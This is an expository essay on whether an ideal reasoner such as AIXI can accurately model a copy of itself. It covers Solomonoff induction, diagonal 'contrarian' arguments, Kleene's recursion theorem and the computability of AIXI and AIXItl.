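# Can an agent accurately model a copy of itself? What incomputability implies for modelling minds

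## The question and the ideas it rests on

Whether a reasoner can accurately model an exact copy of itself is a question in both the theory of computation and game theory. It became pressing with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed in the early 2000s. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could generate and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer program can do what AIXI does, so the worlds it considers do not include any that contain a second AIXI. If AIXI is the standard of ideal reasoning, this raises the question of whether ideal reasoners must misjudge their equals or whether the problem is specific to AIXI's definition.

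*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014), an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, raises this worry in a mock dialogue between Xia, who defends AIXI, and "Rob B", who speaks for Bensinger and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Xia points out that human brains are computable, so AIXI can predict people as well as anyone can. Rob B agrees, but replies that AIXI itself is not among AIXI's hypotheses. He says that if two physically identical AIXI-type agents met, "they could never fully understand each other", and neither could reason directly from its twin's computations to its own. This remark depends on what AIXI's hypotheses contain, but the essay's main complaint is about what Bensinger calls Cartesianism rather than incomputability: AIXI treats itself as standing outside the world, with only sensory bits coming in and action bits going out.

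A year later, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, made a narrower claim: AIXI cannot accurately model a game in which its opponent is another AIXI. All three were then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety. They thought this was a fairly fundamental flaw, because real agents share their world with agents as powerful as they are. They reasoned that AIXI needs more computing power than an environment to predict it, and that it cannot have more than an environment that contains an AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, had listed the meeting of two AIXIs among a set of social questions that he described as largely unexplored.

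"Fully understand" and "accurately model a game" mean different things, and neither phrase is precise enough to prove or refute a claim that uses it. Both also depend on many technical concepts.

### Programs as hypotheses

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It follows a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any other Turing machine given a description of it. If we fix one universal machine U, we can write every program as a string of 0s and 1s that U can run.

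In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used this to turn prediction into arithmetic. Suppose the data so far is a string x. Feed U with the tosses of a fair coin and ask how likely it is to print something that begins with x. Any particular program p of length |p| bits comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so the answer is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over every program p whose output begins with x.

In Solomonoff induction, the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the string x with a 1 added. The method gives shorter programs more weight, in the spirit of Ockham's razor, and keeps every program that fits the data, a principle that *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) traces to Epicurus. The sum also covers worlds with chance in them, since a noisy world is a mixture of deterministic ones.

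The real sum has infinitely many terms, but three are enough to show how it works. Suppose program A is 2 bits long, B is 3 bits and C is 4 bits, with the outputs below. The programs' weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, which add up to 7/16. Dividing each weight by that total gives the starting shares.

| Program | Length | Output | Share at the start | Share after 1, 1, 0 | Share after 1, 1, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
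| A | 2 bits | 1 1 1 1 1 1 … | 4/7 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 1 1 0 1 1 0 … | 2/7 | 2/3 | 0 |
| C | 4 bits | 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 … | 1/7 | 1/3 | 1 |

Suppose C is the true source. The first two symbols are 1s, which all three programs predict, so the weights don't change. For the third symbol, A predicts 1 while B and C predict 0, so the mixture gives 1 a probability of 4/7 and guesses wrong. The 0 eliminates A. B's original weight is twice C's, so the mixture then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3 and guesses wrong again. After that only C remains, and the mixture makes no further mistakes.

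AIXI adds action to this scheme. In each cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ and then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, until a last cycle m. A hypothesis is now a program q that takes the agent's actions as input and prints the observations and rewards that follow. Hutter writes the rule for choosing an action in one line:

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

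The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs q that would output exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ, where ℓ(q) is the length of q. That sum multiplies the total reward still to come. The maxima are taken over the agent's actions, and the other sums average over percepts, which the agent does not control. The maxima and sums alternate because actions and percepts alternate in time, as a chess program alternates between its own best move and its opponent's reply. Once the universal machine, the lifetime m, and the sets of possible actions and percepts are fixed, the formula determines everything that AIXI does. A copy of AIXI is a second agent that uses the same formula with the same machine, lifetime, and sets.

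In the formula, other agents are part of the environment, so q has to produce a rock-paper-scissors opponent's throws along with everything else. Some q does this if the opponent is a program, but none can if the opponent is AIXI, because q would have to contain a nonexistent program for AIXI.

### What a grain of truth guarantees

The set of worlds to which a reasoner gives some positive probability is its hypothesis class. Solomonoff induction has an enormous class, every computable source of data, and Leike calls an agent's situation realizable when the true source belongs to the class. The usual name in game theory is that the reasoner's beliefs contain a grain of truth. The exact condition compares the reasoner's probabilities Q with the true ones P. There has to be some constant c above zero such that

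Q(x) ≥ c · P(x) for every finite string x.

A mixture always meets this condition for each of its members, with c equal to the member's starting share. In the toy example, c is 1/7 for the true program C.

That constant limits how many mistakes the mixture can make. Whenever the mixture guesses wrong, it has given the true symbol a probability of at most one half, so the probability it assigns to the whole true sequence falls by at least half. That probability starts at 1 and can never drop below c, so it can halve at most log₂(1/c) times. For C this is about 2.8, so the mixture can make at most two mistakes, and it made exactly two. For the full Solomonoff mixture, Leike bounds the total number of errors at about 1.4 times the length in bits of any program that prints the sequence, however long the sequence runs.

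When the world involves chance, no predictor can stop making mistakes, but the expected gap between Q and P, measured as a divergence and summed over all time, stays below −ln c. Because this total is finite, the expected gap at each step shrinks towards zero. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result in 1962. If P gives no probability to anything that Q rules out, then with probability one the reasoner's beliefs about the entire future converge to the true probabilities. Solomonoff induction therefore converges to correct beliefs about any computable source, even on questions that involve infinitely many observations, such as whether all ravens are black. It makes few errors along the way, though its confidence in a fully predictable sequence approaches certainty more slowly than any computable rate.

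An agent that acts has a weaker guarantee than one that only predicts. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but it isn't guaranteed to learn what would have followed from actions it never tries. This matters for understanding another agent, because much of what one wants to know about an opponent is how it would respond to a move nobody has made.

When the truth lies outside the class, the constant c that the argument starts from doesn't exist. A hypothesis with probability zero keeps probability zero under any evidence, because Bayes's rule updates a probability by multiplying it. In the toy example, data beginning 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 would eliminate all three programs, and the next update would require dividing by zero. The full mixture avoids this because every finite string has a program that fits it, but the mixture may keep shifting weight from one wrong program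 to another.

A predictor may also do well when the truth is outside its hypothesis class. Leike's example is a coin whose probability of heads is an incomputable number. No hypothesis in the class matches that coin exactly, yet Solomonoff induction converges on it, because a simple computable recipe can estimate the bias from the tosses so far, and its estimates approach the true value. Absence from the hypothesis class therefore removes the guarantee of accurate prediction but does not by itself show that prediction fails. Bensinger's remark moves from the missing guarantee to failure with little argument, and establishing whether that step is sound for two AIXIs requires a proof about AIXIs.

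### Degrees of incomputability

A quantity is computable if some program works it out and then stops with the answer. Quantities can fail to be computable in several ways, some much worse than others, and the halting problem illustrates the differences well. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program p, whether p will eventually stop. This means that a score of 1 if p stops and 0 if it runs for ever is not computable.

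An observer can still estimate the halting score by writing down 0, running p, and changing the 0 to a 1 if p stops. The estimate never decreases and always ends up at the true value, so the halting score is lower semicomputable. But the observer can never confirm a 0 this way, because a program that is still running after a million steps may stop on the next one.

Suppose a pair of programs scores 1 if exactly one of them stops, and 0 otherwise. The estimate starts at 0, rises to 1 when either program stops, and returns to 0 if the other stops too. It can move both ways, but it settles because it changes at most twice. Such quantities are limit-computable, meaning that some program's estimates settle on the true value, with no signal of when they have settled. Leike compares such a program to an algorithm that can be interrupted at any time for a provisional answer. Whether p stops on every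 possible input is a harder question, and no program's estimates settle on the right answer for every p.

Solomonoff's M(x) is lower semicomputable. It can be approximated by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) each time a program p finishes printing x, so the running total only rises. Prediction needs the ratio M(x1)/M(x). The estimates of its numerator and denominator both rise at unknown rates, so the estimated ratio can rise or fall, and the ratio is limit-computable but not lower semicomputable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI is not even limit-computable, contrary to what Hutter had written three years before.

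Bensinger's claim also covers AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI. Hutter designed it to avoid AIXI's incomputability by considering only programs up to a length l and a running time t. AIXItl needs computation time of the order of t·2^l, far more than the limit t for each of its hypotheses. It is therefore also missing from its own hypothesis class, because of its size and running time rather than incomputability.

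### A program can contain its own description

A finite agent can hold a complete model of its copy, even though that model must include the copy's model of the original, which includes a model of the copy, and so on without end. Computer scientists have known this for most of a century, so storage is not what prevents an agent from modelling its copy accurately.

The simplest counterexample is a quine, a program that prints its own text without reading it from a file. Here is one in the language Python:

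`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The part in quotation marks is a template of the whole program with one slot, marked by `%r`. The final instruction prints the template with a quoted copy of the template in the slot, which reproduces the program character for character. This avoids a regress because the program uses the same text twice, once as instructions and once as data.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 generalises the trick. Take any computable procedure F that accepts the text of a program together with some input x. The theorem states that there is a program e which, on every input x, computes F(e, x). In other words, whatever one would like a program to do with its own complete text, such as measuring it, searching it or running it, some program does exactly that. The construction is short:

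1. Write a program T that receives a text t and an input x. It first composes the text d(t) of a new program: "on input x, run t on t and x". It then computes F(d(t), x).
2. Let e be d(T), the program that T composes when t is T's own text.
3. Running e on x means running T on T and x, which computes F(d(T), x). Since d(T) is e, the result is F(e, x).

In a comment on Bensinger's essay, the user cousin_it pointed out that a sufficiently powerful language needs no special device for self-reference, because quines already exist. An exact copy has the same text as the original, so a program that contains its own description also contains its copy's. AIXI is not a program, but its description is still short, consisting of the one-line formula above and a few fixed choices.

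An agent that has a description of itself may still be unable to work out what it will do. AIXI is defined by a formula, but no program can compute its actions from that formula. An ordinary program can run its own code, but if it does so to learn its next action, the simulated copy reaches the same step and starts another simulation, and so on without end. The program can predict its action this way only if something stops the regress.

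### Four senses of "accurate model"

"Accurate model" has so far meant several different things, and an agent can achieve some of them without the others. A chess program and its copy are a convenient example.

*Holding the description* means having the copy's complete text. A chess program can get this text from a duplicate file, and the recursion theorem shows that a program can have it from the start. Copies may have different histories, though, and a program that stores its past games may play differently from a copy that has stored other games. In that case, the full description includes the contents of the copy's memory. Bensinger's twins are physically identical, so their memories match at the moment they meet.

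*Advance prediction* means naming each action before the copy takes it or, if the copy uses chance, giving the right probabilities. The duplicate file provides this only if someone runs it and finishes before the copy acts. Here, a single wrong forecast counts as failure.

*Learned prediction* allows mistakes at first but requires forecasts to become accurate as experience grows. The theorems about a grain of truth establish this kind of accuracy. The forecaster doesn't need a description of what it is predicting. Someone who has watched thousands of the program's games may predict its moves well without having seen its code. Learned prediction has a weaker form, which requires only that the guesses become as good as possible, and a stronger form, which also requires the forecaster's probabilities to become correct. Another of Leike's examples shows the difference. Suppose a coin lands heads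 one time in three, but a forecaster always believes the figure is one in four. The forecaster guesses tails on every toss and so makes the same mistakes as someone who knows the true odds. That may be enough for an agent that only has to guess, but an agent that has to weigh risks will go wrong because it needs the correct probabilities.

*A working explanation* is an account good enough for some purpose. Saying that a chess program looks six moves ahead and values its queen too highly does not predict its next move, but it may be all an opponent needs to set a trap. How good the account must be depends on its purpose, so no single theorem can set the threshold. When people say they understand one another, they mostly mean this kind of understanding, which does not require predicting each other's every word.

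Fallenstein and colleagues' claim about games concerns prediction, in advance or learned. Bensinger's "fully understand" is less clear. If it means predicting everything the twin does in advance, few pairs of minds could do it, computable or not. If it means learning to predict the twin, AIXI has no guarantee of success because the grain of truth is missing, so it might or might not succeed. Even an agent that can't predict its twin exactly might still have a working explanation of it, since the agent can be wrong about many of the twin's actions and still be right about what the twin is trying to do.

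## Proofs that a universal predictor falls outside what it can model

### Running the copy

The most direct way to predict a copy is to run it. Suppose that two identical programs, A and B, play one round of rock-paper-scissors, and that each has the other's complete code. Each program is written to run its opponent to find out its throw, then play the throw that beats it. Neither ever gets an answer, because A starts a simulation of B, the simulated B starts a simulation of A, and so on without end. A program that runs its own code to find out its next action never gets an answer either, for the same reason.

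No program in this chain reaches its second instruction, even with unlimited memory and speed, because each one waits for the result of the next. If A finished after T steps, it would have run all of B and then used at least one more step to choose its own throw, so B would have finished in fewer than T steps. But B is the same program with the same input, so it must take exactly T. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program with these instructions exists, but not that it ever stops.

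The way the players use the prediction causes a contradiction, which is separate from the regress. Suppose a device could instantly tell each player the other's throw. Identical programs with identical input make the same throw, but each player tries to beat the reported throw and no throw beats itself, so any report would be false. If the second instruction were to play the same throw as the opponent, the device could report any throw truthfully, but two programs that simulated each other would still run forever, because the regress comes from the method of prediction.

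A limit on running time would end the regress, but the innermost program would then have to guess. A predictor could also avoid simulation by looking for patterns in the copy's past throws or proving theorems about its code. The regress therefore rules out only simulation. The diagonal argument applies to every method, because it uses just the forecasts, however the predictor makes them.

### A machine that does the opposite

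Let P be any program that reads a finite string of bits and always stops with a probability, in the form of a fraction, that the next bit will be 1. From P we can build a second program, the contrarian, which prints an endless string of bits:

1. Start with the empty string.
2. Run P on the string so far.
3. If P gives 1 a probability above 1/2, print 0. Otherwise print 1.
4. Add the new bit to the string and go back to step 2.

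Because P always stops, each pass through this loop also ends, so the contrarian is an ordinary program with a definite output. At every step it prints a bit that P gave a probability of at most 1/2.

Laplace's rule of succession is a good test case. After n bits, of which k were 1s, the rule gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is 1. The table shows six steps of the rule's contrarian. The fourth column gives each forecast's log-loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that P assigned to the bit that occurred. The log-loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and one bit if it was 1/2.

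| P's probability for a 1 | Contrarian prints | P's probability for that bit | Loss in bits | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1.58 | 2.58 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 3.58 |
| 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 | 1.32 | 4.91 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 5.91 |
| 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 | 1.22 | 7.13 |

The contrarian alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. A child would spot the pattern, but Laplace's rule can't detect it because it only counts how many 1s and 0s have appeared. A programmer could add a check for alternation, but a different contrarian would defeat the improved predictor.

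Any predictor P loses at least one bit at every step against its contrarian, so it loses at least n bits after n steps. A Bayesian mixture does much better on any deterministic sequence in its hypothesis class. Its total loss is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the whole string, so the grain of truth that limits its mistakes also keeps this loss at or below log₂(1/c), where c is the true program's starting share. In the toy example, where c was 1/7, the mixture lost 1.22 bits on the third symbol, 1.58 on the fourth and nothing afterwards, for a total of log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits.

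No mixture can give its own contrarian a starting share. If a mixture P gave its contrarian a share of c > 0, the probability P assigns to the contrarian's first n bits would be at least c, by the grain of truth. It would also be at most 2^(−n), because P gives each of the contrarian's bits a probability of at most 1/2, given the bits before it. Even if c were as small as 2^(−1000), these bounds would contradict each other at bit 1,001. P therefore has no guarantee of learning to predict this sequence, and it does in fact keep failing on it.

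### Putnam's two conditions

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Putnam took Carnap to be specifying a "universal learning machine" and set out to prove that no such machine is possible. His proof, based on Gödel's, was more involved than the one above. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) reduces it to a conflict between two conditions: the method should eventually pick up every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. Each condition is reasonable, but the contrarian shows that no method meets both.

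Solomonoff's 1964 proposal did not meet the second condition. One of the predictors he described was a mixture over all computable sources of data, which he noted was not computable. One obstacle is that no program can list exactly the computable sources. The same is true of the functions on whole numbers that some program computes for every input. If a program could list exactly these functions as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, then g(i) = fᵢ(i) + 1 would also be such a function. But g differs from each fᵢ on input i, so it would be missing from the list.

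A universal predictor must be stronger than its hypotheses because contrarians are easy to build. The contrarian of a predictor P only has to run P, compare the probability P assigns to a 1 with 1/2, and print the less likely bit. Any reasonably rich class of machines that includes P also includes this contrarian, so if P predicts everything in the class correctly, P must lie outside it.

There is no contradiction in a predictor that does lie outside. As Toby Ord and Tien Kieu argue in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, the diagonal method produces a contradiction only when a type of machine can compute its own diagonal function, and a more powerful type can compute the diagonal function of a weaker one. A predictor with access to the answers to the halting problem could learn every computable sequence. Its contrarian would need the same access, and so would not be among the sequences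 it had to learn. We could then build a still stronger predictor for the sequences that machines with this access can produce, and so on upwards. Each predictor in the series covers the machines below it, but a copy is never below the original. (A device that may randomise its answers can escape this pattern, which is how reflective oracles work.)

### How complex a powerful predictor must be

The contrarian's text consists of P's text and a fixed wrapper for the loop. If the wrapper takes 200 bits, the contrarian is 200 bits longer than P, whatever P's length. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) worked out the consequences of this small difference. He measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that prints it. He counted a predictor as able to learn a sequence if, given unlimited time, memory and data, it makes only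 finitely many wrong guesses.

Some very simple predictors learn very complex sequences. A program that always predicts 0 learns any sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros. But a predictor that learns *every* sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n or more. It fails on the sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts, so that sequence must have a complexity above n, and the sequence is only a constant more complex than the predictor. Legg concluded that no computable theory of prediction can be both short and very general, although Solomonoff's incomputable theory is both.

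Legg also showed how to build a predictor that comes close to this limit. It stores one number, h, the count of programs of at most n bits that print for ever. To predict the symbol after the first k, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 symbols, then follows one whose output matches the first k. Once k is large enough, only the h programs that print for ever can print k + 1 symbols, and the predictions are correct from some point on. Storing h takes about n bits, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of n. Someone has to supply h from outside, because no program can compute it for every n. Such a program would yield a short program for a powerful predictor, which Legg's lower bound forbids.

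Such predictors exist for every n, but once n is large enough, a consistent formal system that can express the statement "p learns every sequence up to complexity n" cannot prove it for any particular program p. A program that searches through all the system's proofs for a statement of this form needs only a constant number of bits plus about log₂ n bits to store n. If it found such a proof, it would print a predictor whose complexity is at least about n, which is impossible for so short a program when n is large. Legg put the threshold on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine.

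The sequences that only complex predictors can learn are also very slow to compute. One simple predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, prints the nth symbol within 2ⁿ steps. That predictor takes far more than 2ⁿ steps to make its own forecasts, so it cannot learn the sequence that contradicts each of them.

These results concern predicting every sequence up to some complexity, and predicting a single copy is much easier. If two copies of a program that always finishes computing its next move play each other forever, their moves form a computable sequence. A program only slightly longer than the players can run both and print every move in advance. With a few lines changed, it could instead play against one of them, run that player to get its forecast, and make a different move. Both programs work because they run the player without the player running them.

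### The rank of Solomonoff's mixture

Solomonoff's mixture M is not computable, so a contrarian cannot run it. But a program can approximate M from below, and that might be enough for a contrarian. Whether it is depends on how the mathematician Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's idea precise around 1970.

Levin enlarged the class of hypotheses to include programs that print some symbols and then stop printing. This blocks the argument about lists of functions. If fᵢ(i) may be undefined, then fᵢ(i) + 1 may be undefined as well, and the new function need not differ from the old one. Because some programs print x and nothing more, M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). Mathematicians call a distribution that allows such a shortfall a semimeasure. M is a universal member of the class of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, so in this sense Solomonoff's mixture does belong to its own hypothesis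 class.

But a predictor needs the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and there the diagonal argument returns. Sterkenburg gives a short proof. Suppose a program could approximate these ratios from below, with estimates that only rise towards the true value. We could then write a program that prints the following sequence:

1. Consider longer and longer runs of 1s, and look for one after which the estimated probability of another 1 has risen above 1/2. The search succeeds, because an endless run of 1s is a computable sequence and the mixture learns to predict it.
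2. Print that run, and then a 0.
3. Search in the same way for another run of 1s to follow, and repeat for ever.

The sequence contains infinitely many 0s, and the mixture gives each one a probability below 1/2. But the sequence is computable, and the mixture converges on every computable sequence, so the assumption must be false. The construction requires a program that can confirm that a probability has passed 1/2. An estimate that only rises would allow this, but the actual estimates of the ratio can fall again, so the program can never confirm that it has reached the right moment for its 0.

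Leike and Hutter (2015) first proved this result, with a longer proof, in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. They also ranked several versions of the mixture in the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts questions by how "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. "Program p stops" means that there is a step at which p has stopped. "Program p stops on every input" is harder to decide, because it means that for every input there is such a step. An ordinary computer can approximate limit-computable quantities but nothing harder, and whether a program stops on every input is not limit-computable.

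| Version of the mixture | Probability of a whole string | Probability of the next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable | Limit-computable |
| M, rescaled at each step to remove the leak | Limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| M without the programs that fall silent | Not limit-computable | Not limit-computable |

The first two rows hold for every universal machine, and no entry in them can be improved, since none of the limit-computable quantities is also lower semicomputable. Leike and Hutter proved the last row for particular universal machines. Excluding programs that stop printing, which represent the odd hypothesis that the world simply stops, requires knowing which programs print forever. That is a question of the form "for every input, there is a step".

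Sterkenburg points out that even if we accept limit-computable predictors as legitimate, none of them does as well as all the others. The original diagonal proof still works when it is given the answers to the halting problem, and the two proofs together rule out a universal predictor at every level of the hierarchy.

### The rank of AIXI

AIXI chooses actions as well as predicting, so its contrarian is an environment. Leike and Hutter used one to prove that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine defines it. The proof runs as follows:

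1. Suppose some program computes AIXI's actions. A computable environment can then run that program alongside the agent. It pays a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what the program says, and a reward of 1 in every later round once the agent has done anything else.
2. Since this environment is computable, AIXI gives it some positive weight w.
3. Placed in this environment, AIXI does what the program says and earns nothing. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, so the reward it expects falls towards 0 and eventually drops below w.
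4. The environment still fits everything AIXI has seen, and any departure from the program would earn the full reward there. By AIXI's own calculation, then, a departure is worth at least w.
5. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward, so it departs from the program that was supposed to compute its actions.

An environment that can run AIXI exactly is therefore absent from AIXI's hypothesis class. So is an environment that contains a second AIXI and can present it with any history, because a program for such an environment would yield a program for AIXI. This gives a rigorous basis to Fallenstein and colleagues' argument that AIXI cannot have more computing power than a world that contains an AIXI. The result applies to AIXI's complete policy, which assigns an action to every possible history. A particular game reaches only some of these histories, and AIXI's behaviour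 on those could be simple.

Results about *approximating* AIXI depend on its horizon and on how its definition values a world that might end. AIXI may count rewards up to a fixed lifetime m, or count all future rewards and discount later ones so that the total stays finite. The treatment of endings matters because AIXI's mixture leaks probability. Hutter's original definition for the infinite horizon, the iterative value function, counts rewards only in futures that continue for ever. The recursive value function also counts rewards collected before an end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues without further reward. The first action has the higher value under the recursive function, and the second has the higher value under the iterative function. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike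 and Hutter (2017) consider the recursive function the better definition because it correctly maximises expected reward.

With the iterative function and an infinite horizon, AIXI is not limit-computable for some universal machines. The proof constructs an environment in which AIXI's choice reveals whether program number n stops on every input, a question that no limit-computable method can answer for every n. The environment shows the agent the number n and then offers two buttons. The first gives a reward of 1/2 in every round forever. The second gives a reward of 1 per round while the environment checks one input after another, but the world ends at the first input on which program n never stops. Under the iterative function, the second button has value 1 if program n stops on every input and 0 otherwise. Leike and Hutter chose a universal machine that gives this environment so much weight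 that the values of the two buttons differ by at least 1/8. Even an agent that only comes within 1/9 of the optimum must therefore press the better button, so its choice also answers the question.

This construction fails with the recursive function, because rewards collected before the end now count and the value of the second button no longer jumps between 1 and 0. The value of every action becomes limit-computable, but two actions may have exactly the same value. Their estimated ranking may then keep switching, and no finite amount of computation will show that they are tied. Leike and Hutter avoid this problem by accepting any action whose value is within some small ε of the best. This gives a limit-computable agent with an infinite horizon that comes within ε of optimal, and ε can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate.

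| Value function and horizon | Exact AIXI | AIXI within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative, infinite | Not limit-computable, for some universal machines | Not limit-computable, for some universal machines and some ε |
| Iterative, finite lifetime | Not computable | Limit-computable |
| Recursive, finite or infinite | Not computable | Limit-computable |

The abstracts of both papers on AIXI state without qualification that AIXI is not limit-computable, but this claim fits only the first row. For the other rows, Leike and Hutter's bounds leave open whether exact AIXI is limit-computable. Their results also show that the ε version is incomputable for some universal machines.

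The finite-lifetime results show that no single program can produce AIXI's actions for every lifetime m. For any one m, though, there are only finitely many histories, so AIXI's actions form a finite table, and some program prints that table. Hutter's one-line formula fixes a lifetime, so an AIXI defined that way does have a second AIXI among its hypotheses. This gives it no useful assurance of predicting the second AIXI well, because the bound on the number of mistakes grows with the length of the program. In a ten-round match of rock-paper-scissors, a deterministic player's table has 29,524 entries, one for each sequence of opposing throws that could come before a move, and takes up nearly 47,000 bits. Unless a far shorter program happens to exist, the bound is too large to rule out a mistake in every round.

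### Copies that are not contrarians

Every computable approximation of AIXI is in AIXI's hypothesis class, so AIXI can learn to predict any agent that someone could build, with a total prediction error bounded by the length of the agent's program. The approximations have no such advantage over one another. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal agent should at least be limit-computable, so that it can guide practical research. Sterkenburg objects that anyone who uses such an ideal must eventually stop refining the estimate and act on it. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, and some contrarian does the opposite of what it predicts. If no program can decide when to stop, the ideal was never within practical reach.

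He adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, given a suitable choice of universal machine and limits on the computation. Two approximations may never come to agree on data from a computable source. So knowing that two agents both approximate AIXI tells us little about how well either can predict the other.

An incomputable copy may still be predictable. Sterkenburg proves that on every sequence, whatever produced it, a mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in its class by at most log₂(1/c), where c is that predictor's starting share of the mixture. Suppose AIXI faces a second AIXI, and some computable rule with a share of 2^(−300) forecasts the second one's moves well. AIXI's mixture will then forecast them almost as well, with at most 300 bits of extra loss over the entire game. It can do badly only against behaviour that no computable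 rule forecasts well. Putnam showed that such behaviour is possible, but nobody has yet proved that a second AIXI would behave this way.

The contrarian defeats P because it inverts P's forecasts, but a machine can run P without inverting them. Suppose step 3 of the contrarian instead printed the bit to which P assigns the higher probability, with a 1 in case of a tie. This machine would also run P at every step, but P's best guess would always be right. When P is Laplace's rule, the new machine prints only 1s, and the rule loses about 10 bits over the first 1,000 symbols, compared with about 1,005 bits against the contrarian. Which of the two machines a copy resembles depends on its goals. Two players who both gain by making the same choice have good reason to act as the other predicts, while a rock-paper-scissors player gains by doing something the opponent didn't predict.

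## Limits that remain when agents are finite

Every agent anyone could build is computable, so AIXI can learn to predict it. But a real agent has to predict its copy with limited memory and before a deadline, and the copy has the same memory and speed. A faster or larger machine would remove some of the resulting obstacles, but others are contradictions that no machine could overcome.

### What l and t limit in AIXItl

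*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines AIXItl with a length limit l and a time limit t, which restrict the policies it chooses between, not its hypotheses about the world. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob B calls AIXItl "computable but big" and concludes that it is missing from its own hypotheses. This conclusion assumes that l and t apply to those hypotheses.

In each cycle, every candidate policy proposes an action and states a number w, its estimate of the reward it can collect from then on. A program could exaggerate, so Hutter admits only programs that provably never overstate their value. The algorithm runs as follows:

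1. Search all strings of l_P bits for proofs that some program never overstates its value, and keep the programs with such a proof.
2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for up to t steps. If a program has not answered by then, set its estimate to 0.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate, observe the result, and return to step 3.

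The value that a program p may not overstate is an average over environments:

V(p) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · (the reward p would collect in environment q),

summed over every environment program q that fits the history so far. Neither l nor t appears in this sum, so it includes environments of any length and any running time. AIXItl is itself a program, and a compact one, since its length grows only with the logarithm of l·t·l_P. A world that contains a second AIXItl is therefore computable and appears in the sum. If "hypotheses" means possible worlds, Rob B's claim is false of AIXItl as Hutter defined it. Xia is closer to the definition in replying that AIXItl keeps its self-models in its environment program.

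AIXItl is not among its own candidate policies, because a candidate can use at most t steps per cycle and AIXItl needs about t·2^l. With l = 20 and t = one million, that is about 10^12 steps, or 17 minutes per action on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. The search for proofs takes far longer, about l_P²·2^(l_P) steps. Even for 100-bit proofs (l_P = 100), the same computer would need about 4 × 10^17 years.

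So the twin's world counts towards the value of each policy, but no candidate can run the twin, because that takes a million times as many steps as the million each candidate has. If we raised t to two trillion, a candidate could run the original AIXItl, but the new AIXItl would need about 2 × 10^18 steps, so its own candidates couldn't run it either. A candidate might find a shortcut that predicts the twin with little computation, but it would also have to justify a high estimate in time. Hutter acknowledges that some programs may produce good actions quickly but take unreasonably long to justify them.

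Hutter also considered an agent that does fit Rob B's description. It plans with a mixture over environments of at most l bits and t steps, and a world containing its twin exceeds the time limit. He dismissed it as practically useless. In chess, it would need 2^l times as long as a brute-force player just to outdo it, and brute-force players with a reasonable amount of time are very weak.

The factor 2^l comes from searching through every candidate, so an agent that works differently need not incur it. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, a post about agents that are part of the world they reason about, argued that theories of ideal reasoning often take a set of practical strategies and recommend searching all of them for the best, even though that search is not itself a practical strategy. The commenter's analogy was a strong chess player, who may play much like someone who consults every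 possible chess player, but without consulting them. Hutter reported that by 2012 other approximations of AIXI had learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

### What becomes decidable in a finite world

Hibbard (2014), in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, proposes removing infinity from the theory. Physicists estimate that the universe can hold at most 10^120 bits, so Hibbard replaces Turing machines with programs that have limited memory. The halting problem is decidable for such programs because a machine with n bits of memory can be in at most 2^n states. If a deterministic machine is still running after 2^n steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever.

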